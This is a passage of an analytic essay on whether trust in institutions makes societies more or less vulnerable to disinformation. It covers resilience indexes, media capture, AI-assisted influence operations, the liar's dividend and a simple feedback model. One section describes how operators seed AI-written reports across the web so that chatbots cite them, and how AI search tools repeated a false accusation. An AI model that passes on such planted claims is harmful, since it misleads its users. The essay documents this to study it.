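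| Sweden | 62.8 | 29.8 | 27.7 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 68 |
| Portugal | 16.9 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 57 |
| Spain | 41.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 57 |
| Albania | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 19 |

Estonia scores higher than Sweden, although its people are barely half as likely to trust others, because its schools more than make up for the 3 points it loses on trust. Spaniards are more than twice as likely as the Portuguese to trust others, but the two countries tie at 57 because Portugal has a freer press. Denmark has the highest trust of all 41 societies and Albania the lowest, but trust accounts for less than 8 of the 52 points between their scores.

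A high rank is therefore weak evidence of how much trust a country has. The order near the top also depends on the weights, which the institute set according to how important it considers each factor. If it had left trust out and scaled up the other weights, Estonia would have ranked first instead of sixth.

### Can the rankings show that trust protects?

Neither ranking can show that trust protects a society, because both are based on the assumption that it does. Both give countries credit for high trust, so Denmark would still gain 9.5 points for it even if trust made no difference or did harm. To test whether trust protects a society, researchers would need to compare the scores with the damage that false information or actual operations did in each country, and neither ranking includes that damage.

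Humprecht and colleagues compared their seven indicators with an outside measure, a 2018 survey for the *Digital News Report* that asked people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. Countries with higher media trust reported less exposure. With the other six indicators held constant, a country one standard deviation higher in trust was 0.56 standard deviations lower in reported exposure. Low social media use and a small market were also associated with less exposure. The results for polarisation and shared media were the opposite of what the researchers expected, though neither was statistically significant. The seven indicators accounted for 83% of the differences between countries.

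This is weaker support than it seems, because reported exposure is a poor measure of harm. As the researchers note, people who believe a made-up story won't report having seen one. People who distrust journalists may also report true stories as made up. And because the trust and exposure figures come from the same survey, a negative view of the news could produce both answers even if no more false stories were circulating.

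When the researchers replaced the public's answers with experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties, media trust no longer predicted the outcome significantly, and only populism and social media use did. The indicators then accounted for 40% of the differences between countries, which the researchers call relatively high. But with only 18 countries, seven sets of random numbers would account for about 41% on average, so the 40% is no better than chance unless the researchers had already adjusted for this. The 83% is well above that level, but it depends on the survey answers. The effect of trust is also hard to isolate in such a small sample because countries with high media trust tend to be less polarised.

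A larger study, *Distributed Discovery of News and Perceived Misinformation Exposure* (Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023), found the same link with perceived exposure to misinformation. It applied five of the seven factors to 91,061 people in 46 countries. People in countries with higher media trust were less likely to say that they had seen false or misleading information about politics or COVID-19 in the past week. The link held after the researchers allowed for age, education and news habits, but the country a person lived in accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in answers. Chan and colleagues also stress that perceived exposure differs from actual exposure. In one survey, 54% of American internet users said they had come across misinformation in the previous week, while studies of what people read suggest that it reaches small audiences.

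Patterns across countries may not hold for the individuals within them. Boulianne and colleagues raise this problem, and in their four-country survey, people who trusted the national news were no more resilient than others. In a follow-up study of six countries, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues found that the factors behind resilience differ between countries.

The Open Society Institute – Sofia found that low-scoring countries tend to have more people who avoid the news. Bulgaria has the highest share, at 63%, compared with about 30% or less in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands. This fits the idea that people give up on outlets they don't trust. But people who avoid the news may also avoid false stories, so an operation might reach fewer of them. The institute also found that people in low-scoring countries worry less about Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own security.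 Albania, Kosovo and Georgia are exceptions, and Georgia has fought a war with Russia. A country's history and foreign policy could explain these attitudes as easily as disinformation could.

A country can rank as resilient to disinformation and still have a serious problem with it. Humprecht and colleagues place the United Kingdom in their most resilient group and describe the BBC as highly trusted, yet they call disinformation a major problem in the Brexit campaign. They suggest that a heated, polarised debate can make a resilient country vulnerable to a wide-reaching campaign. Lithuanians report encountering disinformation more often than Finns do, but experts also rate Lithuania as facing more foreign interference, so the difference may reflect the number of attacks more than the country's vulnerability to each one. Balčytienė and Horowitz add that years of hostile propaganda may have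 lowered Lithuanians' trust in the first place. They conclude that even with 30 indicators, it is difficult to judge how resilient a country is, partly because some distrust may be healthy caution.

Defenders of the rankings reply that they never offered these as proof. The Open Society Institute – Sofia cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and offers its index as a basis for debate and research. Humprecht and colleagues call their framework a conceptual map, argue that they used the best data available, and ask others to test it with better data. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* revises the framework by adding media capture to the indicators. Balčytienė and Horowitz want governments to monitor the indicators regularly as a "general roadmap", despite their contradictions.

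This is a fair defence of using the rankings to decide what to study, but a weaker one of using them to make policy, because a government needs to know which factors are causes. Better schools and a freer press are worth having even if they do nothing against propaganda, but higher trust is worth having only if the institutions deserve it. For researchers, the most useful entries may be countries with tied scores. Portugal and Spain are neighbours with the same score and very different levels of generalized trust, so researchers would learn more about trust by comparing how the same false story fared in both than from their positions in the index.

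## The view that trust can be exploited and distrust can protect

A trusting public may be easier to deceive than a suspicious one, because trust helps whoever receives it, including liars. The rankings nonetheless give a country credit for trust of every kind. Trusting people may believe strangers too readily, rely on a source that lies to them, or mistake a forgery for a trustworthy source. These are separate arguments, and evidence for one lends little support to the others. Research on gullibility and on dishonest sources covers deception and false information in general, while the evidence on forgery comes mostly from operations in 2026 that used AI.

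### Are trusting people easier to deceive?

Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They consider it only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Levine thinks the habit is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and someone who checked every statement would get little done. But it means that a liar who avoids these prompts will usually succeed. When people do catch a lie, they mostly do so later, from evidence or a confession, and seldom from the liar's manner.

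The value of suspicion depends on how many messages are true. Suppose a trusting reader believes 90% of true messages and 70% of false ones, while a suspicious reader believes 50% of true messages and 30% of false ones. Their discernment, the difference between these two rates, is the same. If 95 of every 100 messages are true, the trusting reader judges 87 correctly on average and the suspicious reader 51. The suspicious reader believes two fewer falsehoods but rejects 38 more truths, so suspicion is better only if believing a falsehood does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. If half the messages were false, the two readers would be right equally often. Cheap AI text could therefore strengthen the case for suspicion if it raised the share of false messages people read, but most known AI campaigns reached too few people to do that.

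Truth-default theory describes a habit that nearly everyone has, in Romania as well as in Denmark, so it does not by itself imply that high-trust societies are in more danger. Someone who thinks most people can be trusted may need a stronger prompt before she becomes suspicious, but that is an additional claim.

Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, found evidence against this view. In experiments in the 1990s, he and his colleagues had strangers talk in a group and then play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner but both do better if neither cheats. Players with high generalized trust predicted their partners' choices more accurately than those with low trust. In related work with written descriptions of people, high trusters also reacted more strongly to signs of dishonesty.

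Yamagishi's high trusters were not gullible. His explanation is that people who expect strangers to cheat them avoid strangers, and so never learn to tell the honest from the dishonest. The causation could also run the other way, since a good judge of character can trust strangers more safely.

Propaganda gives a good judge of character much less evidence to go on. Yamagishi's players had met their partners and talked to them, whereas someone who comes across a false article has only a text and perhaps a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. People also tend to find out when a partner in ordinary life has cheated them, and can learn from it, but few readers find out that an article came from a foreign operator. The hardest case is the Iranian exile operation that copied a real activist's writing style, because a friend who had correctly judged the activist to be honest would have had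 more reason to believe the impostor.

Yamagishi's finding about signs of dishonesty probably applies better to influence operations. When a false story is about a distant event, the sign will usually be someone else's warning, and people who take warnings seriously should stop believing the story sooner. But they also have to trust whoever issues the warning, so this finding supports the view that low trust leaves a society exposed. At most, the laboratory evidence rules out the simple claim that trusting strangers makes a person easy to fool.

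### When the trusted source lies

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the aim of rebuilding trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later talks, she argues that people should trust only those who deserve it. In her view, institutions should aim to become more trustworthy and to give the public evidence it can check. If a state broadcaster invents stories, it misleads the viewers who trust it most, so the government can mislead them without using fake accounts.

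The political scientist Pippa Norris develops a similar position in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022). She calls it credulous to trust an institution that doesn't merit trust, and cynical to distrust one that does. A sceptic decides whether to trust an institution based on its record.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applies the idea to the Visegrád countries (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia). In Poland, the Law and Justice party, which governed until December 2023, turned the public broadcaster TVP into what many on the left saw as the party's own propaganda channel. In 2022 Poland fell to 66th in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom ranking, its lowest position ever. Free journalism had declined more there than in Czechia or Slovakia, yet Poles reported more trust in the media than people in the other three countries, and the framework by Humprecht and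 colleagues counts that trust as a strength.

The researchers responded by adding a measure of media capture, meaning control of news outlets by a government or by owners allied with it. Their Media Capture Index combines five expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, an academic database: censorship, journalists' self-censorship, bias against the opposition, the range of views online, and whether major outlets criticise the government. Despite the index's name, a higher score means less capture. Hungary scores 0.10, Poland 0.32, Czechia 0.64 and Slovakia 0.80.

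The index then changes how much credit a country gets for media trust. The researchers expected high trust to count for less where capture is heavy, and Poland did lose much of its credit. Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia had looked fairly similar in the original framework. When the researchers grouped the countries again, Poland and Hungary formed a group of their own, while Czechia and Slovakia joined Greece, Italy and Spain.

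Like the rankings it corrects, the new one partly reflects what its makers already believed about trust. They also tested it, by comparing the indicators in 20 European countries with how much disinformation people said they had come across. They conclude that high trust combined with heavy capture goes with more exposure, but their published figures seem to point the other way. In their model, one unit more of media trust goes with a change in reported exposure of

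−0.302 + 0.365*F*,

where *F* is the Media Capture Index. With the index values as printed, this comes to about −0.27 for Hungary and −0.01 for Slovakia. Trust therefore goes with less reported exposure where capture is heaviest, and makes almost no difference where it is lightest. Rescaling the index would not alter the direction. Reversing it would, but then the model would imply that capture itself reduces exposure, which makes little sense.

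The result does not refute the argument, because people who believe an invented story don't report having seen one. The formula may therefore reflect Hungarians' trust in captured channels rather than their safety. Ten predictors are also a lot for 20 countries. The case that trust in captured media is a weakness rests on O'Neill's reasoning and on what is known about the broadcasters, and nobody has yet measured its size.

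National averages also don't show which outlets people trust. The most widely used outlet in Poland was TVN, a foreign-owned television company critical of the government, so some of the trust Poles reported may have been well placed. Hungarians had little trust in news overall but comparatively high trust in the news they used themselves, and 60% got news from RTL Klub, another foreign-owned broadcaster, which stressed its independence. This suggests that people can distrust captured outlets without rejecting all news. To confirm it, researchers would need to ask each respondent about specific channels.

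The study mostly describes the years up to 2020, so its ratings are out of date. Poland's press freedom ranking rose in 2023 for the first time in eight years. Law and Justice then lost power, and the researchers regard the new government's moves to restore TVP's independence as an important first step. The situation in Slovakia, the best rated of the four, has worsened. In 2024 Robert Fico's government closed the public broadcaster RTVS, which Slovaks had considered their most objective news source, and replaced it with a new one. Hungary's 0.10 reflects the control that Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had built up by about 2020, not the state of Hungarian media in late 2026.

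Such reversals are a problem for anyone who recommends distrust as protection. A Pole who learned to disbelieve TVP under the old government was right to, but if she disbelieves it out of habit after it has improved, she will miss accurate reports. A Slovak who still trusts the public broadcaster because it used to be good risks believing inaccurate ones.

### Forging a trusted source

Even people who trust the right institutions can be deceived by someone impersonating one. In Peru, Russian operators posed as Lima's education authority and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a wartime nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools complied and sent back photographs, according to the operators' own reports, which Lautman (2026) describes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible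 Links to Prigozhin's Network*. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one of the events. The story then appeared in the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people professing support for Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

A more suspicious head teacher might have phoned the authority and exposed the fraud. But schools receive genuine instructions all the time, and few could function if they verified each one.

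The same operators ran the Social Research Center, the fake research institute whose staff didn't know who employed them. It presented itself as a platform on India's relations with Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An invented director named Mia Clark hired and paid the researchers, who produced much of the material in the center's more than 60 articles. Because their work was real, little about it would have prompted suspicion.

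The institute may not be why the operation earned a five on the Breakout Scale. The widest documented effects came from the Bandera story and from fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government had to issue a denial. AI-generated fakes were also a minority of the operators' work. The most successful forgery of 2026 that OpenAI disclosed therefore owed more to impersonation, an old technique, than to AI.

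AI seems to have mattered more to an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of them. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 under four of the false names. Other pieces appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can post to without review, so the operators did not have to fool an editor every time. Linvill, one of the DC Weekly researchers, told NPR that AI helped the writing pass as authentic, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years earlier. The articles drew few comments or reactions.

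An influence operation that looks credible may still not find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and one on migration carried the name of an Australian food scientist. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute also listed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, who had never heard of it. The institute disputes the press coverage of OpenAI's findings. Typical posts got few views, though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000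 to 20,000 followers each.

In all these cases the operators used a reputation that someone else had earned. This supports the view that trust can be exploited, but it doesn't show that a distrustful country is safer. A reader who dismisses every research institute will ignore the Burke Institute, but also the real scholars whose work it copied. Distrust of institutions protects people only from fake institutions. Where few people believe officials or think tanks, operators can imitate whoever people do believe, as the Iranian exile group did when it impersonated an activist to his own contacts.

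### Planted claims in chatbots

Some operators now write for chatbots, which search the web and paraphrase what they find. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank but has no address, no named staff and apparently no legal existence. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports and over 560,000 words on the institute's site in nine days in August 2026. Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026) found that almost every headline was a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the reports as written by AI.

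The reports cite genuine sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, so a reader who checked the references would often find a real document. The slant comes from which sources the reports choose and how often they repeat them. One academic study of antisemitic comments on Facebook appears 454 times across 88 of the reports. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, told the magazine Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, and that the reports have both. Another contractor for Israel built nine websites and a simulated AI platform to test in advance what material such a platform would pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026).

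Piro, the New York company behind Hanover, registered the site with the US Justice Department as material distributed for the Israeli government. One filing, dated 7 August, contains the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), a report presented as original research. But people who read a chatbot's answer are unlikely to search a government register to find out who sponsored one of its sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in reply to neutral questions. The tests show that the method can work, but they do not measure how many users received such answers or changed their minds.

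A claim can also get into chatbots without any such preparation. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about President Zelenskyy's extravagance. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.

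The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, a period in which a claim is circulating but reliable reporting on it doesn't yet exist. A newspaper can wait to print an accusation until it has checked it, but a chatbot answers at once and may have little to draw on except the accusation itself. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots.

| Case | What the operators forged | Measured reach | Breakout rating |
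|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | Research institute, education authority, recordings | Over 60 institute articles; coverage in Peruvian and Polish news; official denials | 5 |
| Iranian false journalists | Seven bylines | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few comments | 4 |
| International Burke Institute | Research institute | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
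| Hanover Institute | American think tank | 124 reports; cited by two chatbots in tests | None published |
| Talarico video | Accusation on video | Over 850,000 viewers in a day; repeated by three AI tools | None published |

These figures measure different things, and none shows how many people believed the message. The Talarico video reached the largest counted audience, on X, before the chatbots spread it. There is no audience figure for the chatbots, so they may have added a great deal to the video's reach or almost nothing.

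### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

A planted claim in a chatbot's answer does harm only if people believe the chatbot. The comparison of Denmark and Romania by Lucau and colleagues gives little sign that people who trust parliament and the press also tend to trust AI, a pattern that would leave high-trust countries especially exposed. Danes are far more likely than Romanians to trust their parliament, but they rated their trust in AI at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, while Romanians rated theirs at 4.1. Trust in journalism doesn't seem to transfer automatically to AI either. In a separate survey, 72% of Danes trusted the news in their country and only 32% trusted ChatGPT.

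The scores come from an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Across all the countries in the study, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the organisations that develop it and the rules that govern it. Romanians were again more confident, as 47% considered current laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 36% of Danes. Romanians who have a low opinion of politicians may still believe that chatbots have been made safe.

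The comparison can't support much more than that. It covers only two countries, with an online panel of about 1,000 people in each. Graduates made up 56% of the Romanian panel and 45% of the Danish one, which may have raised the Romanian score. The interviews, held between November 2024 and January 2025, covered AI in general, not chatbots as a source of news. National averages also can't show whether the Romanians who distrust parliament are the ones who trust AI. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they have given up on newspapers, while others reject both.

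Use of generative AI differs more between Denmark and Romania than trust does. According to Eurostat, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians in 2025 had used it in the previous three months. If a chatbot repeated a false claim to the same share of its users in both countries, and they were equally likely to believe it, the claim would mislead 2.7 times as large a share of Danes as of Romanians. Denmark, the high-trust country, would then be more vulnerable to false claims from chatbots because more Danes use them, not because Danes are more trusting. Even this is uncertain, because the KPMG study, which asked about all kinds of AI, found slightly more regular users in Romania, and neither survey measured how many people ask a chatbot about the news.

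## The view that trust is the target

An influence operation that convinces nobody can still do harm if it makes people less willing to believe honest sources. On the third view, this is the main harm such campaigns do. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks foreign interference, argues that Russia no longer needs masses of troll-farm posts to undermine trust in US institutions and "belief in the existence of truth itself", because American politics is already so inflamed that a small push is enough. If so, trust is what a campaign damages, as well as something that may affect how much damage it does.

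### The firehose of falsehood

Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, described a style of propaganda that seems better suited to spreading doubt than to winning belief. They wrote for RAND, an American research organisation, years before language models could produce convincing articles. In their account, Russian propaganda comes in huge volumes through many channels, is fast, continuous and repetitive, mixes truth freely with invention, and makes no effort to be consistent. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered a string of theories about who had done it and how, very few of them plausible.

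Contradictions would be a mistake in a campaign to make people believe one account, since someone who hears five incompatible explanations can accept at most one. But she may decide that nobody really knows what happened, which helps a guilty government almost as much as a successful lie would. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) reports a talk in which Paul summed up the aim as "A falling tide sinks all boats". If most sources deserve distrust, people will probably discount the few good ones too.

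An operator's false stories should lower a reader's trust in honest ones only if she can't tell the sources apart. Suppose she sees 100 stories, of which 90 are true, and can't tell which. She should give each one a 90% chance of being true. If an operator adds 100 false stories that look the same, only 90 of the 200 are true, and she should cut her confidence in every story to 45%. But if she can recognise the operator's stories, she can ignore them and remain 90% confident in the rest.

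The firehose argument also relies less on doubt than its reputation suggests. Most of the psychology that Paul and Matthews cite explains why volume persuades. People tend to accept what they hear first, what they hear often and what they hear from several sources, and they may remember a claim after forgetting that they distrusted its source. Paul and Matthews add that a flood of propaganda can also work by confusing people or drowning out accurate reports. The research they review consists largely of general experiments on persuasion, and they say only that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success". Their paper therefore gives more support to the claim that a flood of propaganda can persuade people than to the claim that it leaves them doubting everything.

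### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help guilty people who never make one, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this benefit the liar's dividend. For example, a minister secretly filmed taking a bribe can say that the video is a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI.

Suppose viewers thought there was a 20% chance that the minister was corrupt before they saw the video. If they think such a video is 30 times as likely to appear when a minister is guilty as when he is innocent, they should now be 88% sure of his guilt. If they have learned that anyone can forge a video, they may think it is only twice as likely to appear when he is guilty, and they should then be 33% sure. The video is genuine in both cases, and the viewers' doubt is reasonable given what they know. Chesney and Citron point out that the liar's dividend grows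 as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes, so warnings about fakes also give liars a better excuse.

Low trust could increase or reduce the dividend. Chesney and Citron expected it to grow as distrust of the news media grew, presumably because a journalist who confirms that a video is genuine won't convince people who think journalists lie. But the minister also needs people to believe his denial, and a public that thinks all politicians lie has little reason to believe him. The result probably depends on whether people distrust the journalist or the minister more. Chesney and Citron reasoned from hypothetical cases, but researchers have since tested the idea in experiments.

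They also expected deepfakes about institutions to find "a primed audience" where distrust is already strong. This is the first view's argument about forged letters, applied to a loss of trust.

### What Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns seek

Governments want different things from influence operations, and lower trust is only one of them. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), examined 540 incidents of foreign manipulation from 2025 and grouped the techniques into dismissing criticism, distorting facts, distracting, dismaying and dividing. Russian incidents mostly involved distortion and division, while Chinese ones mostly involved dismissing criticism of China as biased. The EEAS firmly linked only 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and it warns that its sample doesn't represent all such activity.

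Russian campaigns come closest to the third view, but they also have other goals. A later EEAS (2026) report says that they aimed to weaken trust in democratic processes around elections in countries such as Romania, Germany and Moldova. Leaked documents cover Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitated the websites of established news media. According to the Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), it aimed to weaken support for Ukraine and promote pro-Russian stories as well as to sow mistrust in Western democracies. The contractor behind it, the Social Design Agency, also had electoral targets. Jukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, reports that one internal document defined success in Germany as 20% in the polls for the far-right party AfD, and that another set the same figure for National Rally in France. A voter who switched to the AfD because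 of the campaign would count as a success even if she trusted her neighbours and the courts as much as before.

China more often seeks approval or silence. The EEAS describes efforts to present China as a force for peace and a reliable trading partner. It also describes "transnational information suppression", the use of threats and incentives to make critics abroad censor themselves. If an exile stops writing about Xinjiang because police have visited her parents, there is no false post to find, and her readers' trust in their own institutions need not change. In the 2022 US congressional elections, China stepped up its efforts to deepen social divisions but still focused more on helping or hurting a small number of candidates, according to a US intelligence assessment reported in ABC 17 News' *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle*.

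Iran seems to have tried to make the 2026 US-Israeli war against it unpopular. In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, the American think tank CSIS analysed 9,012 posts from the war's first weeks, taken from the feeds of 19 accounts on the social network Bluesky. CSIS chose the accounts because they resembled earlier Iranian operations, but it doesn't claim to have proved that Iran ran them. Posts that played on divisions within Western countries, for instance by calling the war a distraction from a scandal, averaged 150 reposts, compared with 54 for posts that blamed Israel and 45 for posts that praised Iran's forces. About 42% of the posts came from other accounts that the 19 had reposted, so the averages partly reflect those accounts' popularity. Turning against the war also doesn't necessarily mean losing trust in the government, since an American might oppose it just because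 petrol costs too much.

Russia, China and Iran might all use elections to attack trust directly. A 2024 memorandum by the US National Intelligence Council, partly reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Foreign Threats to Elections*, predicted that the three governments would try to cast doubt on the legitimacy of the presidential election after voting ended, perhaps with AI-generated pictures of officials tampering with the vote. It added that they might claim to have interfered when they had not. Such a claim would only need people to believe that a successful operation had taken place.

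### How poor AI content could still lower trust

Operators who want people to believe a story need it to be convincing, but quantity may be enough for those who want people to doubt everything, and quantity is what AI supplies most easily. According to Paul and Matthews, a former Russian commenter described 12-hour shifts with a quota of 135 comments, or about one every five minutes. A language model could write that many in minutes. The EEAS describes the operators' aim as "not precision but presence", and found AI in 147 incidents in 2025, up from 41 the year before.

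Clumsy fakes could lower trust among people who aren't fooled by them. Someone who spots three bad videos in a week may wonder how many better ones she took for real. People who have never seen a fake could also lose trust, because they hear from news reports and official warnings that fakes are everywhere. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation, told Lawfare about a "weird constructivist feedback loop" in which a threat becomes significant because people think it is huge.

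The obvious difficulty with this view is the material's limited reach. The EEAS says that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was of low quality, drew little organic engagement and had limited impact. It also says that such material erodes "the very principle of trust in the information environment", but offers no measurements of trust to support this. Videos that hardly anyone watches can't do much to a country's trust directly, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the damage comes from publicity about the videos. Bad fakes might even reassure people that they can tell what is real.

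### Why aims are not evidence of effect

A plan to destroy trust shows only what an operator hoped to achieve, or what he told a paying client. For example, the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, had a target of 20% support for the AfD in Germany. The party won about 21% of the vote in the February 2025 election, but immigration and a weak economy could explain that result on their own.

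Official descriptions of an adversary's aims have a similar weakness, because analysts often infer the aims from the content. The EEAS inferred Russia's and China's objectives from the techniques it observed. The National Intelligence Council based its predictions largely on past behaviour and said it had no information about specific plans to target the administration of the election after voting ended. More recent American statements give little detail. The 2025 US threat assessment says that Russia uses deepfakes to "stoke further fear", according to Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026). The 2026 assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026).

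The third view is also too easy to confirm, because a campaign can be counted as a success whether or not people believe its false story. If they reject it, someone can always say that it was meant to sow doubt. To test the view, researchers would have to both measure trust before and after a campaign and compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't.

### A model in which trust is both predictor and target

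If trust affects how much damage influence operations do, and that damage lowers trust, the two can form a feedback loop. A small model can illustrate the consequences, but its numbers are not estimates for any country.

Let *T* be the level of trust in a society's institutions, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the level that the institutions' conduct supports. Each year trust moves a fifth of the way back towards *S*, and a campaign takes away an amount *D*:

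next year's trust = *T* + 0.2(*S* − *T*) − *D*.

Two hypothetical societies have supported levels of 0.6 and 0.4. Each starts at its supported level and then faces a campaign of strength 0.05 every year. Trust falls until the yearly recovery equals the yearly damage, and then stays there. The outcome depends on how the damage varies with trust.

In the first case the damage grows with distrust, so *D* = 0.05(1 − *T*). This would be right if distrustful people found accusations more plausible and rejected denials. In its first year the campaign takes 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 from the high-trust society, or 2 points on a scale of 100. Trust is then 0.58. In the second year the society recovers a fifth of the 0.02 it has lost, which is 0.004, but the campaign takes 0.021, slightly more than before because trust is lower. Trust drops to 0.563. It stops falling when

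0.2(0.6 − *T*) = 0.05(1 − *T*).

Multiplying out gives 0.12 − 0.2*T* = 0.05 − 0.05*T*, so 0.15*T* = 0.07 and *T* is about 0.47, a loss of 13 points for the high-trust society. For the low-trust society, the same steps give 0.15*T* = 0.03, so *T* is 0.20 and the loss is 20 points.

In the second case, the campaign lowers trust by 0.05 a year, however much trust there is. In the third, it lowers trust by 0.05*T* a year, a fixed share of the remaining trust, so the loss is smaller for people who have little trust.

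| How damage varies with trust | Yearly damage | High-trust society | Low-trust society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distrust | 0.05(1 − *T*) | 60 to 47, a loss of 13 | 40 to 20, a loss of 20 |
| Does not vary | 0.05 | 60 to 35, a loss of 25 | 40 to 15, a loss of 25 |
| Grows with trust | 0.05*T* | 60 to 48, a loss of 12 | 40 to 32, a loss of 8 |

Low trust makes a society more vulnerable in the first case, makes no difference in the second and protects it in the third. The answer to the whole question therefore depends on whether damage grows with distrust. The third view doesn't settle this, because trust is the target in all three cases. Losses can't be compared across rows, because a flat 0.05 is a heavier attack than 0.05 multiplied by a fraction.

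The high-trust society ends up with more trust in every case, even when both societies lose a fifth of their trust and it therefore loses more points. Someone who cares about the final level, perhaps because a country needs a certain amount of trust to settle a disputed election, could reasonably prefer to live in the high-trust society even then.

The feedback accounts for only a minority of each loss. If the damage in the first case stayed at its first-year level, the two societies would lose 10 and 15 points. The campaign becomes more effective as trust falls, which adds about 3 and 5 points to those losses.

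In the second case, propaganda lowers trust, but trust has no effect on the damage. If a hostile neighbour attacked only some countries, a survey would find less trust in the countries with more propaganda, and researchers could wrongly conclude that low trust had made them vulnerable. Lithuania may be a real example. Separating the two explanations requires measurements over several years, and the yearly changes are small. A first-year loss of 2 or 3 points is within the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people.

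The final loss depends only on the ratio between the campaign's strength and the recovery rate, so recovery matters as much as the attack. If trust moved back by only a tenth of the gap each year instead of a fifth, the high-trust society in the first case would lose 40 points instead of 13, and the low-trust society would lose all 40 of its points. Doubling the campaign's strength would have the same effect. If recovery doubled to two fifths a year, the losses would shrink to about 6 and 9 points, even if no posts were blocked.

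Nobody knows how quickly trust actually recovers, and the rate probably differs between kinds of trust. The jump in Dutch trust in the government around the 2025 election is a poor guide to that rate, because a change of government may have raised the level of trust that the government's conduct supports.

An attacker can also lower the supported level. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Online Influence Campaigns*, note that when hackers breach an institution's private network, the public may question its ability to protect their information. If the hackers steal voters' records from an election authority, that doubt is partly correct, because the authority did fail to protect them. In the model, *S* falls, and the public has no reason to return to its old level of trust until the authority's security improves.

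## Do people and countries with less trust believe more false claims?

People who distrust institutions are somewhat more likely than others to believe conspiracy theories and false stories about those in power. Distrust of strangers seems to work differently. In one four-country survey, people who trusted strangers believed more false claims than people who didn't. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret, because countries with little trust also tend to have more corruption and a less free press. Nearly all of this research concerns false information in general, and only a few experiments used text written by AI. The research tests whether distrust makes people more likely to believe false claims, but influence operations can also do harm in other ways.

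### Trust in institutions

The broadest evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis that averages 426 estimates from 67 studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Political trust (trust in governments, parliaments, politicians and public health authorities) had a correlation of −0.23 with belief in conspiracy theories (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.12). Its correlations with vaccination and with following pandemic rules were about half as strong, at 0.10 and 0.11.

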